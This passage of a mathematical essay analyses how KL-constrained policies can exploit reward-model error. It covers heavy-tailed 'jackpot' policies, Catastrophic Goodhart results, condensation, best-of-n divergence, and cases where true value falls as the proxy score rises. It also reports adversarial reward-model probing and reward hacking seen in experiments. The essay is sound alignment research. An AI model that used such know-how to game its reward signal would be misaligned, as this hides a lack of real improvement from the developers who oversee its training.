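ε(K) ≤ √(2vK) + cK.

The square-root term is larger up to a budget of 2v/c², and the linear term is larger beyond that. This fits Mroueh's description of sub-gamma tails as interpolating between sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential ones. Bernstein's inequality for bounded errors is the special case in which c is a third of the largest possible excess over the mean.

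The constant v must be at least the variance for the condition to hold near λ = 0, and c must be at least 1/λ_max, since otherwise the right-hand side would be finite at some λ where Λ is infinite. Any error with finite variance and a positive ceiling satisfies the condition for large enough v and c. The exponential error satisfies it with v = c = 1, the smallest values possible. With these constants, the bound at a budget of 10 nats is 14.5, while the true value is 12.6. The bound has the correct slope for large budgets, but its lower-order term is a square root instead of a logarithm.

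The square of a Gaussian variable is another example. In the study of social and brain networks discussed earlier, the worst-case squared loss rose by about 2ρ₀√K for small budgets, where ρ₀ was the original average loss. If the uncertainty were exactly normal, the loss would be sub-gamma with v = 2ρ₀² and c = 2ρ₀, so it would rise by at most 2ρ₀(√K + K) at any budget. At large budgets, each extra nat can therefore add about twice the original average loss.

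### When no tilted policy uses the whole budget

For the exponential error, the tilted mean grows without limit as λ approaches the ceiling, so some tilted policy uses up any given budget. This can fail for an error whose tail is only slightly thinner. Take a density on positive x proportional to

exp(−x)/(1 + x)³.

The ceiling on λ is again 1, but this time Λ is finite there. The strongest tilt, λ = 1, cancels the exponential factor and leaves the density 2/(1 + x)³, whose mean is exactly 1. The reference policy's mean error is 0.354, so tilting can raise the mean by at most 0.646, even though the errors have no upper limit. The resulting policy, P₁, has a divergence of only 0.483 nats from the reference policy.

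Policies with larger budgets can still do more damage. Beyond 0.483 nats, the smallest bound is always the one at λ = 1, which gives

ε(K) = K + Λ(1) = K + 0.163.

The frontier is curved up to a KL budget of 0.483 nats and exactly straight beyond that. With a budget of 10 nats, the mean error is at most 10.52.

No policy attains this limit. The identity behind the change-of-measure inequality implies that a policy on the straight part of the frontier would have zero divergence from P₁ and so would equal P₁, but P₁ has a mean error of 1.

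Policies can come as close to the line as they like, however. One way is to follow P₁ for most outputs and, with a small probability, draw from the reference policy's outputs with errors above some very high threshold. The policies below all use 10 nats:

| Share of outputs with enormous errors | Average size of those errors | Mean error of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 9.66 |
| 1% | 939 | 10.38 |
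| 0.1% | 9,500 | 10.50 |

The reference policy produces an error above T with probability roughly exp(−T)/T³, so conditioning on such an error takes about T + 3 log T nats. Giving a share δ of outputs such errors takes about δT + 3δ log T nats and adds about δT to the mean error. As δ shrinks with δT held fixed, the logarithmic term goes to zero. Each unit added to the mean error then takes one nat, which is the slope of the line.

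*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) proves that the least KL divergence equals the Legendre transform even when no tilted policy has the required mean. For a finite ceiling, the proof tilts by exp(λ·min(X, b)), so the weights stop growing once the error reaches b. This cap keeps the average weight finite even when λ is slightly above the ceiling. Raising b and lowering λ towards the ceiling brings the divergence down to the value of the Legendre transform.

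Any sequence of policies that approaches the limit must also approach P₁, because the shortfall from the frontier is at least KL(Q‖P₁) when λ = 1. The last policy in the table is within 0.02 nats of P₁, but its mean error is more than ten times that of P₁. Léonard (2007), in *Entropic Projections and Dominating Points*, credits Csiszár with discovering this behaviour and calls the limiting distribution a generalized entropic projection. Csiszár's example had 1 + x³ in place of (1 + x)³, and its tilted mean also cannot exceed 1.

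In this case, the effect of a KL penalty changes abruptly at a coefficient of 1. An optimizer that maximizes penalized error ends at a tilted policy with a mean error of at most 1 if the coefficient is 1 or more. If it is even slightly lower, the objective has no maximum. No coefficient makes the optimizer settle at a divergence of, say, 5 nats.

### Steepness and condensation

The two examples differ in whether Λ is steep, which in large-deviation theory means that its slope becomes infinite as λ approaches the edge of the range where Λ is finite. *Two examples of non strictly convex large deviations* (2014) lists steepness among the conditions of the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, which extends Cramér's theorem beyond independent draws. The slope of Λ is the rise in average error under the tilted policy, so if Λ is steep at a finite edge, tilting can raise that average by any amount.

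The exponential error is steep, but the error with the extra factor 1/(1 + x)³ is not. If the factor were 1/(1 + x)² instead, Λ would still be finite at λ = 1, but the tilted mean would grow without limit as λ approaches 1, and for every budget some tilted policy would use all of it. The exponential factor in the density determines how much KL each additional unit of error requires when the error is large, while the power of 1 + x determines whether some policy reaches the frontier at every budget.

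For independent draws, Cramér's theorem holds with or without steepness, but steepness affects what the rare samples look like. If 1,000 exponential errors average 10, then by the conditional limit theorem they look like draws from an exponential distribution with mean 10, and the largest is typically about 75. If the errors instead come from the density with the factor 1/(1 + x)³ and average 10, nearly all of them look like draws from P₁, which has mean 1, and a single error of about 9,000 raises the average to 10.

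Physicists call this condensation. *Condensation and extremes for a fluctuating number of independent random variables* (2020) describes how one term dominates the rest when positive variables with a subexponential distribution have an unusually large sum. (Subexponential here means that the tail decays more slowly than an exponential, whereas Zhang and colleagues use sub-exponential for a tail that decays at least as fast as an exponential.) For power laws, *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) explains that the largest term accounts for the difference between the sum and its expected value.

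The results on condensation apply here even though the reference error has a thinner tail than an exponential. Tilting multiplies the probability of every sample with a given total by the same factor, exp(λ × total), and this factor cancels once the total is fixed. Draws from the reference policy with a given total therefore have exactly the same distribution as draws from P₁ with that total. Since P₁ has a power-law tail, the results apply to both, with the excess measured from P₁'s mean of 1 instead of the reference mean of 0.354.

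Léonard checks the exponent directly in Csiszár's example. The probability that one draw out of n supplies the whole excess while the rest follow P₁ shrinks at the exponential rate given by Λ*. The rate is the same if several draws share the excess, provided that their fraction of the sample tends to zero. The exponent alone therefore does not determine how many enormous errors there are. The power-law factor makes a single one more likely, but it changes the probability only polynomially in n.

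## Error with a heavy tail

Some errors have a tail so heavy that the average of exp(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. Power laws are like this, and so are lognormal errors and errors whose chance of exceeding t falls like exp(−t^β) with β below 1. The Legendre transform then has only λ = 0 left to use, where λx − Λ(λ) is zero, so

Λ*(x) = 0 for every x > 0.

The bound (K + Λ(λ))/λ is infinite at every λ, but an infinite bound doesn't prove that a policy can reach enormous errors. Tilting can't prove it either, because the tilted policies don't exist when the weights exp(λX) have an infinite total. The proof instead uses a simpler kind of policy.

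### Rare jackpots

Pick a high threshold t and a small probability q. With probability q, draw from the outputs with errors above t, and otherwise follow the reference policy. Always drawing from above t would take log(1/P(X > t)) nats, like any filter. KL divergence is convex, so doing it a fraction q of the time takes at most that fraction of the nats:

KL(Q‖P) ≤ q · log(1/P(X > t)).

The average error rises by at least q(t − μ), so each nat adds at least (t − μ)/log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, this ratio has no upper limit. If it had one, log(1/P(X > t)) would be at least ct for all large t and some positive c. The tail would then be no heavier than exp(−ct), and Λ would be finite for positive λ below c, which a heavy tail rules out. So ε(K) is infinite for every positive K.

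Take a Pareto error, which exceeds t with probability t^(−2) for t above 1 and has a mean of 2. Let the budget be 0.1 nats and the threshold one million. Errors above the threshold have probability 10^(−12), and log(10^12) is 27.6, so q can be 0.1/27.6, or about 0.0036. Those errors average two million, so the average error rises by about 7,200. A threshold of one thousand would give a rise of only 14, and a threshold of one billion a rise of 4.8 million. (The inequality is a little wasteful. At a threshold of one million the policy really uses 0.076 nats, and spending the full 0.1 would bring the rise to about 9,400.)

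More than 99.6% of this policy's answers come from the reference policy. Someone who read 100 of this policy's answers would have a 70% chance of seeing no jackpot.

For tails of the form exp(−t^β), q is K/t^β and the rise is about K·t^(1−β). With β = 1 the threshold cancels and the rise is K, which is the linear growth of the exponential case. With β below 1 the rise grows without limit as t does, though much more slowly than for a power law. The rows below all use 0.1 nats and a threshold of one million:

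| Tail of the error | Probability of an error above a million | q | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−2) | 10^(−12) | 0.0036 | 7,200 |
| Lognormal (log of the error is standard normal) | 10^(−43) | 0.0010 | 1,100 |
| exp(−√t) | 10^(−434) | 0.0001 | 100 |
| exp(−t) | 10^(−434,294) | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |

Infinite exploitable error matters less in practice for some tails than for others, because no training run is likely to find an output with probability 10^(−434). If the rarest outputs an optimizer can find have a probability of about two in a billion, the same budget raises the average error by about 220 for the Pareto tail and by only 2.2 for the exp(−√t) tail.

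Some policies within the budget have an infinite mean error. A Pareto error with tail 1/t has an infinite mean, yet its KL divergence from the error with tail t^(−2) is only 0.307 nats. Drawing from it a tenth of the time, and from the t^(−2) error otherwise, lowers the divergence to at most 0.031 nats and still gives an infinite mean. *What's in a ball?* likewise shows that KL balls of any radius around a lognormal or power-law financial model contain alternatives with infinite expected losses.

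Adding the KL divergence in the other direction to the budget wouldn't help. A jackpot policy keeps at least a fraction 1 − q of every output's reference probability, so this divergence is at most log(1/(1 − q)), which is 0.0036 nats in the Pareto example. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) finds that, for power-law models, the worst-case probability of exceeding x falls only like 1/log x when a budget limits the sum of the two divergences.

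### One huge draw

A rate function of zero means the probability of an unusually high average shrinks more slowly than any exponential in the number of draws. Suppose 10,000 answers have Pareto errors with mean 2. For their average to reach 3, the total must exceed its expected value by 10,000. A single error that large has probability 10^(−8), and any of the 10,000 answers could have one, so the probability of reaching that average is about 10^(−4). With a million answers, it is still about 10^(−6). By comparison, the probability that 10,000 exponential errors with mean 1 have an average of at least 2 is roughly exp(−3,070).

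*Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) proves that, for power-law tails, the probability that a sum of n draws exceeds a high level has the same order as n times the probability that one draw does. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel, 2026) traces the corresponding result for tails exp(−t^β), with 0 < β < 1, to Nagaev's work in the 1960s. The log of the probability grows in magnitude like n^β instead of n, so dividing it by n, as Cramér's theorem does, gives zero in the limit. With β = 1/2 and 10,000 answers, the probability that the average is one unit too high is roughly exp(−100).

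Gantert and colleagues show that the source of the total excess changes at about n^(1/(2−β)), which is 464 for 10,000 answers with β = 1/2. Well below that, the excess comes from many draws that are each slightly too high and the Gaussian formula holds, while well above it one draw supplies nearly all of the excess.

This is condensation again. Only some errors with an exponential tail show it, but it is typical of heavy-tailed errors, as Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) note in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*. *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums* (2025) calls it the big-jump principle. An answer picked at random from such a sample is the huge one with probability 1/n and otherwise looks like ordinary output, so this is a jackpot policy with q = 1/n. In the condensation example with an exponential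 tail, each extra unit of average error took one nat, but here the nats per draw go to zero as n grows.

### The theorem for RLHF

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a learned reward model, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They showed that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive δ, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below δ. They hold c fixed and give outputs with reward above t a total probability of c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, while the divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(X > t)), which goes to zero as t grows.

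The theorem also requires that the chosen token determine the next state and that the reward depend only on the finished text. Language models meet both conditions, the first because each token is appended to the text. The proof reweights whole answers by a factor that depends only on their reward. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities, and the divergence between the policies equals that between the reward distributions. The proof then turns the reweighted distribution into a policy that picks one token at a time, using each token's conditional probability given the text so far.

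This requires no assumption about how error relates to true value. If the true value is light-tailed, its exploitable gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Policies close enough to the base model can therefore have an enormous average reward and almost no improvement in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it at any coefficient, because the penalized reward has no maximum. They also prove that good outcomes are possible when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value.

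The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing. They are more worried about a hard cap on divergence. A policy that has reached the cap can still raise its average reward by making its rare, very high rewards even higher, and it can free up the divergence this requires by making its ordinary answers somewhat worse.

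True value can stall or fall, depending on what the overrated outputs are like. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example of the strong law in which the largest errors fall on the outputs with the lowest true value. In their example, the true value averages 1 and the error has a power-law tail. With the tail t^(−2), keeping only outputs that score above 100 lowers the average true value to about 0.0001, and with the lighter tail t^(−3), to about 0.000001. A jackpot policy with q = 0.0036 would do far less harm here, since it replaces less than half a percent of the answers.

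### The tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the mid-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier, but the Hill estimator, which infers a power-law exponent from the largest values in a sample, was consistent with a light tail. The Llama text matters more because it comes from a realistic reference policy.

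These are tails of the reward, not of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled by another heavy tail. I am more concerned about the sample size.

Suppose only one output in a million has a Pareto error and the rest have none. A sample of 16,000 outputs would contain none of these errors 98% of the time and would look light-tailed. A KL budget of 0.1 nats could still raise the average error by about 4,800, compared with 7,200 if every output had a Pareto error.

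Kwa and colleagues recognize that sampling probes the extreme tail poorly, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences directly, using an optimization method called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, or roughly 10 nats per token, making it about as unlikely as random tokens. Producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. With the same divergence, a filter could keep only the top one in about 630,000 answers. The search did not cover every sequence, so better ones may exist.

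Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their theoretical example is a jackpot policy that works without knowing a threshold in advance. It draws n values with tail exp(−t^θ), keeps the largest with probability c/log n, and otherwise keeps one at random. The KL divergence stays bounded as n grows, while for θ below 1 the gain grows at least like (log n)^(1/θ − 1). This growth is slow when the policy has to find jackpots by sampling. With θ = 1/2 and c = 0.1, a million draws give a gain of about 1.5, and a trillion give about 2.9. For the same tails, they prove that the gain stays finite under a cap on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does.

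They also made a reward heavy-tailed on purpose by raising the absolute value of each score from a small proxy reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This stretches the tail without changing the ranking of answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against these scores and took the gold scores from a stronger reward model that training never used. Under a KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising with divergence, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the reward, instead of raising it to a power, gave the same pattern. The powers also make large scores much larger relative to the penalty (a score of 3 becomes 6,561 at the 8th power), so part of the collapse may come from too weak a penalty. In another experiment, policies that attacked a reward model under a KL penalty produced scores with a heavier upper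 tail than a normal distribution, although the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy.

### Bounded scores

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so the error is bounded, Λ is finite everywhere, and ε(K) is finite. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but still count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

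How much the bound helps depends on where it lies. Replacing every Pareto error above a cap with the cap itself gives these values for a budget of 0.1 nats:

| Cap on the error | Exploitable error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,700 |

The mean error under the reference policy is about 2 in every row, and a budget of 0.1 nats can more than double it even under the lowest cap. With 10 nats, every answer can have an error of 100 under the lowest cap, because selecting only outputs with that error takes 9.2 nats. Under the highest cap, the same budget can raise the average error by more than 380,000.

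The same reasoning applies to a single answer. If its error exceeds the mean by x and its reference probability is p, a small budget K can raise the average error by at least Kx/log(1/p). A bound on the error is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with log(1/p) for the answers whose error is near the bound. By this measure the sequence that attacked Starling was harmless, because the reward model would have to overrate an answer that improbable by about 134 points for it to add one point to the average within a budget of 10 nats.

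Developers can also impose a bound by clipping the score. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the true reward is heavy-tailed, since clipped rewards give a stock-trading agent no extra incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. *What's in a ball?* makes a related objection to truncating financial models, because the cutoff is always somewhat arbitrary. Clipping the score limits how much an answer can be overrated only if the true value has a lower limit. An answer with a clipped score of 1 and a true value of minus one million is overrated by more than a million.

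## A proxy that adds error to true value

An output's proxy score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the proxy's error. The policy that attains ε(K) tilts the reference policy towards high X, whereas training tilts it towards high U. A policy trained to increase U usually exploits less error than ε(K), by an amount that depends on the joint distribution of V and X.

### A guarantee on true value

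Under any policy, the gain in average proxy score is the gain in true value plus the rise in error. The rise in error is at most ε(K), so

gain in true value ≥ gain in proxy score − ε(K).

This holds regardless of how value and error are related. Developers can use samples to estimate the policy's proxy gain and its divergence from the reference policy. To calculate ε(K), they also need the distribution of the error under the reference policy. They can estimate this by comparing proxy scores with careful human judgements, although a sample will miss rare errors.

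Suppose a policy has used 1.95 nats and the errors are those of the three answers, so ε(K) is 2.78. If the proxy score has risen by 4, the true value has risen by at least 1.22. If the proxy score has risen by only 2, the true value may have fallen by as much as 0.78.

### Gaussian value with two kinds of error

Let the proxy be U = V + X, where true value V and error X are independent and normal, each with variance 1. The policy with the highest expected proxy score within the KL budget reweights outputs by exp(λU), which is exp(λV) times exp(λX). This raises the means of V and X by λ each and uses λ²/2 nats on each, so half of the proxy gain is true value at every budget. With 10 nats, λ is √10, so value and error each rise by 3.16 and the proxy rises by 6.32. A policy that maximized error alone could raise it by 4.47 with the same budget, so the inequality guarantees a gain in value of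 at least 6.32 − 4.47 = 1.85.

If the error is instead exponential with mean 1, it has the same variance. The tilt still raises value by λ, but it raises error by λ/(1 − λ), and λ must stay below 1. A policy tilted towards this proxy therefore raises true value by less than 1, however large the budget.

| Error | KL budget (nats) | Rise in value | Rise in error | ε(K) | Guaranteed rise in value |
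|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 1.85 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 5.86 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.65 | 1.83 | 2.15 | 0.33 |
| Exponential | 10 | 0.92 | 12.15 | 12.6 | 0.46 |
| Exponential | 100 | 0.99 | 104.2 | 104.7 | 0.50 |

With exponential error, the optimizer comes close to the worst case. At 10 nats, the error reaches 96% of ε(K), even though the optimizer is not maximizing error directly.

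The ceiling on value depends on the error's scale. If the exponential error has mean 0.1 instead of 1, λ can go up to 10, and so can the rise in value. A budget of 10 nats then raises value by about 4.4 and error by only 0.08. There is almost no exploitation at this budget, but with a large enough budget, nearly all of the additional score would still come from error.

### The two-dimensional rate function

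One function describes all of these cases. The joint cumulant generating function gives value and error separate tilt parameters:

Λ(s, t) = log E_P[exp(s(V − E_P[V]) + t(X − μ))].

Its Legendre transform,

Λ*(v, x) = sup over s and t of {sv + tx − Λ(s, t)},

is the least KL divergence that raises average value by v and average error by x at the same time. The proof is the one for a single variable, with sV + tX in place of λX. Tilting towards error means s = 0, and tilting towards the proxy means s = t = λ.

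When V and X are independent, the joint function splits into a sum, and so does its transform. For the two Gaussians,

Λ*(v, x) = v²/2 + x²/2,

so the pairs (v, x) within reach of 10 nats fill a disc of radius 4.47. The policy that pursues error ends at the point of the disc with the largest x, where v is zero. The policy that pursues the proxy ends where v + x is largest, on the diagonal.

For exponential error,

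Λ*(v, x) = v²/2 + x − log(1 + x).

At value v and error x, raising value slightly takes v nats per unit, and raising error takes x/(1 + x) nats per unit. An optimizer that maximizes the sum raises whichever takes fewer nats per unit until the two rates are equal. The rate for error is always below 1, so v stays below 1 however large the budget. Of the 10 nats, the optimizer uses 0.43 on value and 9.57 on error. With Gaussian error, it uses 5 on each.

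Mroueh instead bounds the true gain from above by the proxy gain minus a penalty for overestimation. When the error is independent of value, this penalty is the error's Λ(λ)/λ. At 10 nats, the bound is 4.74 for Gaussian error and 11.3 for exponential error, while the true gains are 3.16 and 0.92. The frontier for value alone gives a tighter bound of 4.47 in both cases, because no policy can raise value by more than one that optimizes value directly with the same KL budget.

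Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the gap in reward gain between optimizing a proxy and optimizing the true reward scales with the proxy's error and with the inverse of the KL penalty coefficient. They use this gap to explain why aggressive optimization leads to reward hacking. In the special case where the error X is independent of the true value V, the factor exp(λX) doesn't change the distribution of V. Optimizing the proxy and optimizing the true reward therefore give exactly the same average true value if the penalty coefficient is the same and both tilted policies exist, but optimizing the proxy moves the policy further from the reference.

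### When does true value grow without limit?

Besides their theorem on heavy-tailed reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average true value goes to infinity as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero, provided that value and error are independent and both light-tailed, value has no upper limit, and the proxy score has a continuous distribution.

The exponential example contradicts this as stated. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(tx) times the probability of exceeding x goes to infinity for every positive t. It does not define light-tailed separately, so the natural reading is "not heavy-tailed". For the exponential error with mean 1, the product is exp((t − 1)x), which does not go to infinity when t is 1 or less. The error is therefore light-tailed, and the Gaussian value meets the other conditions. But the optimal policy has λ = 1/β, so it exists only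 while β is above 1. As β falls towards 1, the gain in value approaches 1, and at or below 1 there is no optimal policy whose value could go to infinity. The published proof assumes that the tilted policy exists at each β.

If the averages of exp(λX) and exp(λV) are finite for every λ, the tilted policy exists for every positive β. It raises average true value by the slope of V's cumulant generating function at λ = 1/β. As λ grows, average true value approaches the upper limit of V, or grows without bound if V has no upper limit.

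Another of their theorems models optimization as keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and this one does exclude exponential error. It requires the ratio P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) to tend to 0 as t grows, but for exponential error the ratio is always 1/e. If one applies this filter to the exponential example anyway, the average gain in value again tends to 1. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post that grew into the paper, also correctly requires tails lighter than an exponential.

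The gain in true value can grow without limit but very slowly. Suppose the true value is Gaussian and the error's tail is slightly thinner than exponential, with the probability of exceeding t falling like exp(−t^1.1). At large KL budgets K, the gain in true value grows like K^(1/11), so a budget 100 times larger multiplies the gain by only about 1.5.

### When error depends on value

When the error is independent of true value, tilting a policy towards the proxy cannot lower true value, which is the outcome people worry about most. This is because the slope that gives the rise in value is never negative and never shrinks as λ grows.

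Without independence, tilting towards the proxy multiplies the probability of each level of true value v by

exp(λv) · E_P[exp(λX) | V = v].

The first factor gives more weight to good outputs, while the second gives more weight to outputs with the most exploitable errors. If those outputs are bad, the second factor can outweigh the first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted average of a true part and a spurious part, and a conditional average of this kind determines how training changes the distribution of the true part. In its two-point example, training lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked predictive.

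Unbiased errors with thin tails are enough to cause this. Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a true value of 1, and the proxy scores them exactly. The other half are bad, with a true value of −1, and their errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Tilting towards the proxy multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(2λ² − 2λ), which is below 1 for small λ and enormous for large λ:

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy score | Average true value |
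|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 4.27 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 8.46 | 6.89 | −0.96 |

As the KL budget grows, true value rises, peaks at about a fifth of a nat, and then falls well below where it started, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample. True value is standard normal. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 when the value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If the error were independent of value, with variance 4, filtering for ever higher scores would raise the average value without limit. Here it doesn't, because the highest scores almost all come from mediocre outputs with large errors. The paper gives the limit of the average value as 0, but it should be 1, because among those outputs the ones with values near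 1 need slightly less error to pass the threshold. Even with this correction, the example shows that making a proxy more accurate on the best and worst outputs can remove most of the benefit of optimizing it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had assumed, and work out the Gaussian case in full. Let value have variance a, error variance b, and their covariance be c. When a filter keeps only outputs with proxy scores above a high threshold m, the average true value is about

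m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Tilting gives the same split. The fraction (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) of any proxy gain is a gain in true value, and with a budget of K nats the true value changes by (a + c)√(2K/(a + b + 2c)).

They assume that value varies more than error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because a + c is the covariance between true value and proxy score under the reference policy, and its sign determines whether optimization raises or lowers true value at every budget. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the covariance is negative, and a budget of 10 nats raises the proxy score by 6.32 but lowers true value by 1.58. So in the jointly Gaussian case, a developer could spot a harmful proxy from ordinary reference outputs. The same check would miss the problem with the two groups of good and bad outputs, where the proxy and true value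 are positively correlated under the reference policy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the Gaussian outcome benign when value keeps growing, even though the correlation between proxy and value among the surviving outputs goes to zero. The correlation falls because the filter leaves only a narrow range of proxy scores. When value and error are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the correlation starts at 0.71, and a filter that uses 10 nats cuts it to about 0.2. Tilting moves the mean without changing any variance, so the correlation stays at 0.71 at every budget.

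Dependence between the error and true value can also help. A policy tilted towards the proxy reweights all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so its average error depends only on the average error at each score. If that is zero at every score, the tilted policy exploits no error, however large ε(K) is. In the Gaussian case this happens when c = −b. A reward model that predicts true value without bias at each score would have this property, but the lack of bias is hardest to check at very high scores, which the reference policy almost never produces.

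### Is independence ever realistic?

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found independent error implausible. A proxy usually works in the setting that motivated it and fails elsewhere. For example, smiling faces are a good sign of happy people until the world contains more inanimate copies of faces than people. An expert's opinion of a proposal is informative unless the proposal manipulates the expert, and the reviewer did not expect manipulation to behave like random noise.

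Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", because ending up no better than the reference policy is not very bad. One of the post's writers replied that the aim was to show that proxies can fail even when error and value are independent. The writer thought cases where optimization does real harm matter more overall, but knew of no simple assumption about dependence that would capture them. Another suggestion in the discussion was that thin-tailed error at every level of true value might be enough to prevent failure. The good and bad outputs above satisfy that condition, but true value still ends up below where it started.

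*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a later forum post in the series, calls the independence assumption the weakest part of the earlier work and drops it from the result on heavy-tailed error, but the positive result for light tails still needs it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that real reward models seem to violate independence, and suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though open reward models look light-tailed. They also say the reward models in those experiments may instead have had heavy-tailed error. I find dependence the more natural explanation, because the highest-scoring text is often visibly bad. When Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model with a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", its answers came to consist largely of that word.

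The inequality based on ε(K) does not require independence, and neither does a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw, cited in a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. The theorem bounds the gap between proxy and true reward using their correlation under the reference policy and a cap on chi-squared divergence. As in the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, the cap limits the rise in error to a multiple of the error's standard deviation, which is small when the correlation is high. But a chi-squared cap restricts the policy much more than a KL budget does. With two independent Gaussians, the policy that uses 10 nats of KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 485 million, so the bound allows the error to rise by 22,000 when the actual rise is 3.16. A cap tight enough to be useful would rule out that policy. According to the comment, the method should therefore help mainly when the reference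 policy is already capable.

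## Best-of-n sampling, for one draw and for long outputs

Best-of-n sampling takes n draws from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. It needs no training, and its divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula, so we can calculate how close it comes to the frontier. Unless stated otherwise, we assume below that it scores draws by the error itself, which is the worst case for a developer.

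### The divergence of best-of-n

Suppose first that no two outputs have the same score. Let u be an output's percentile, the probability that a random output from the reference policy scores lower. Under the reference policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs has a percentile below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The log of the density ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

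KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores. OpenAI explains it intuitively by saying that best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. A filter that did exactly that would have a divergence of log n. Best-of-n is slightly less strict, so its divergence is up to one nat lower.

The divergence is 1.40 nats for 10 draws and 5.91 nats for 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, so OpenAI considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

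For a language model, which has finitely many outputs and can produce the same one twice, the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers used it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n outputs 1 with probability 1 − 2^(−n), so its divergence cannot exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

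Ties can only lower the divergence, which we can show by attaching a random number to each draw to break ties. Pairs of output and random number have no ties, so the formula is exact for them. Discarding the random number can't increase the divergence, because merging outcomes never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Mroueh gives a related proof that writes the scores as functions of exponential random variables, which extends the bound to infinitely many outputs.

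The three answers have many ties:

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL (nats) | Mean error | Largest mean error at the true KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.54 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.60 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The formula is nearly exact for long, varied answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a reference probability above p, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)p. With p at one in a billion and n at 1,000 draws, that bound is about 0.002 nats. But for prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", they found that the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. They propose an estimator that uses the reference probability of the chosen output and stays close to the true divergence in their experiments.

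### Distance from the frontier

With 1,000 draws and no ties, the budget is 5.91 nats. A filter with the same divergence would keep the top one in 368 outputs. For errors with a standard deviation of 1, the three methods raise the average error by these amounts:

| Error | Filter | Best-of-1,000 | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.08 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| Exponential | 5.91 | 6.49 | 8.12 |

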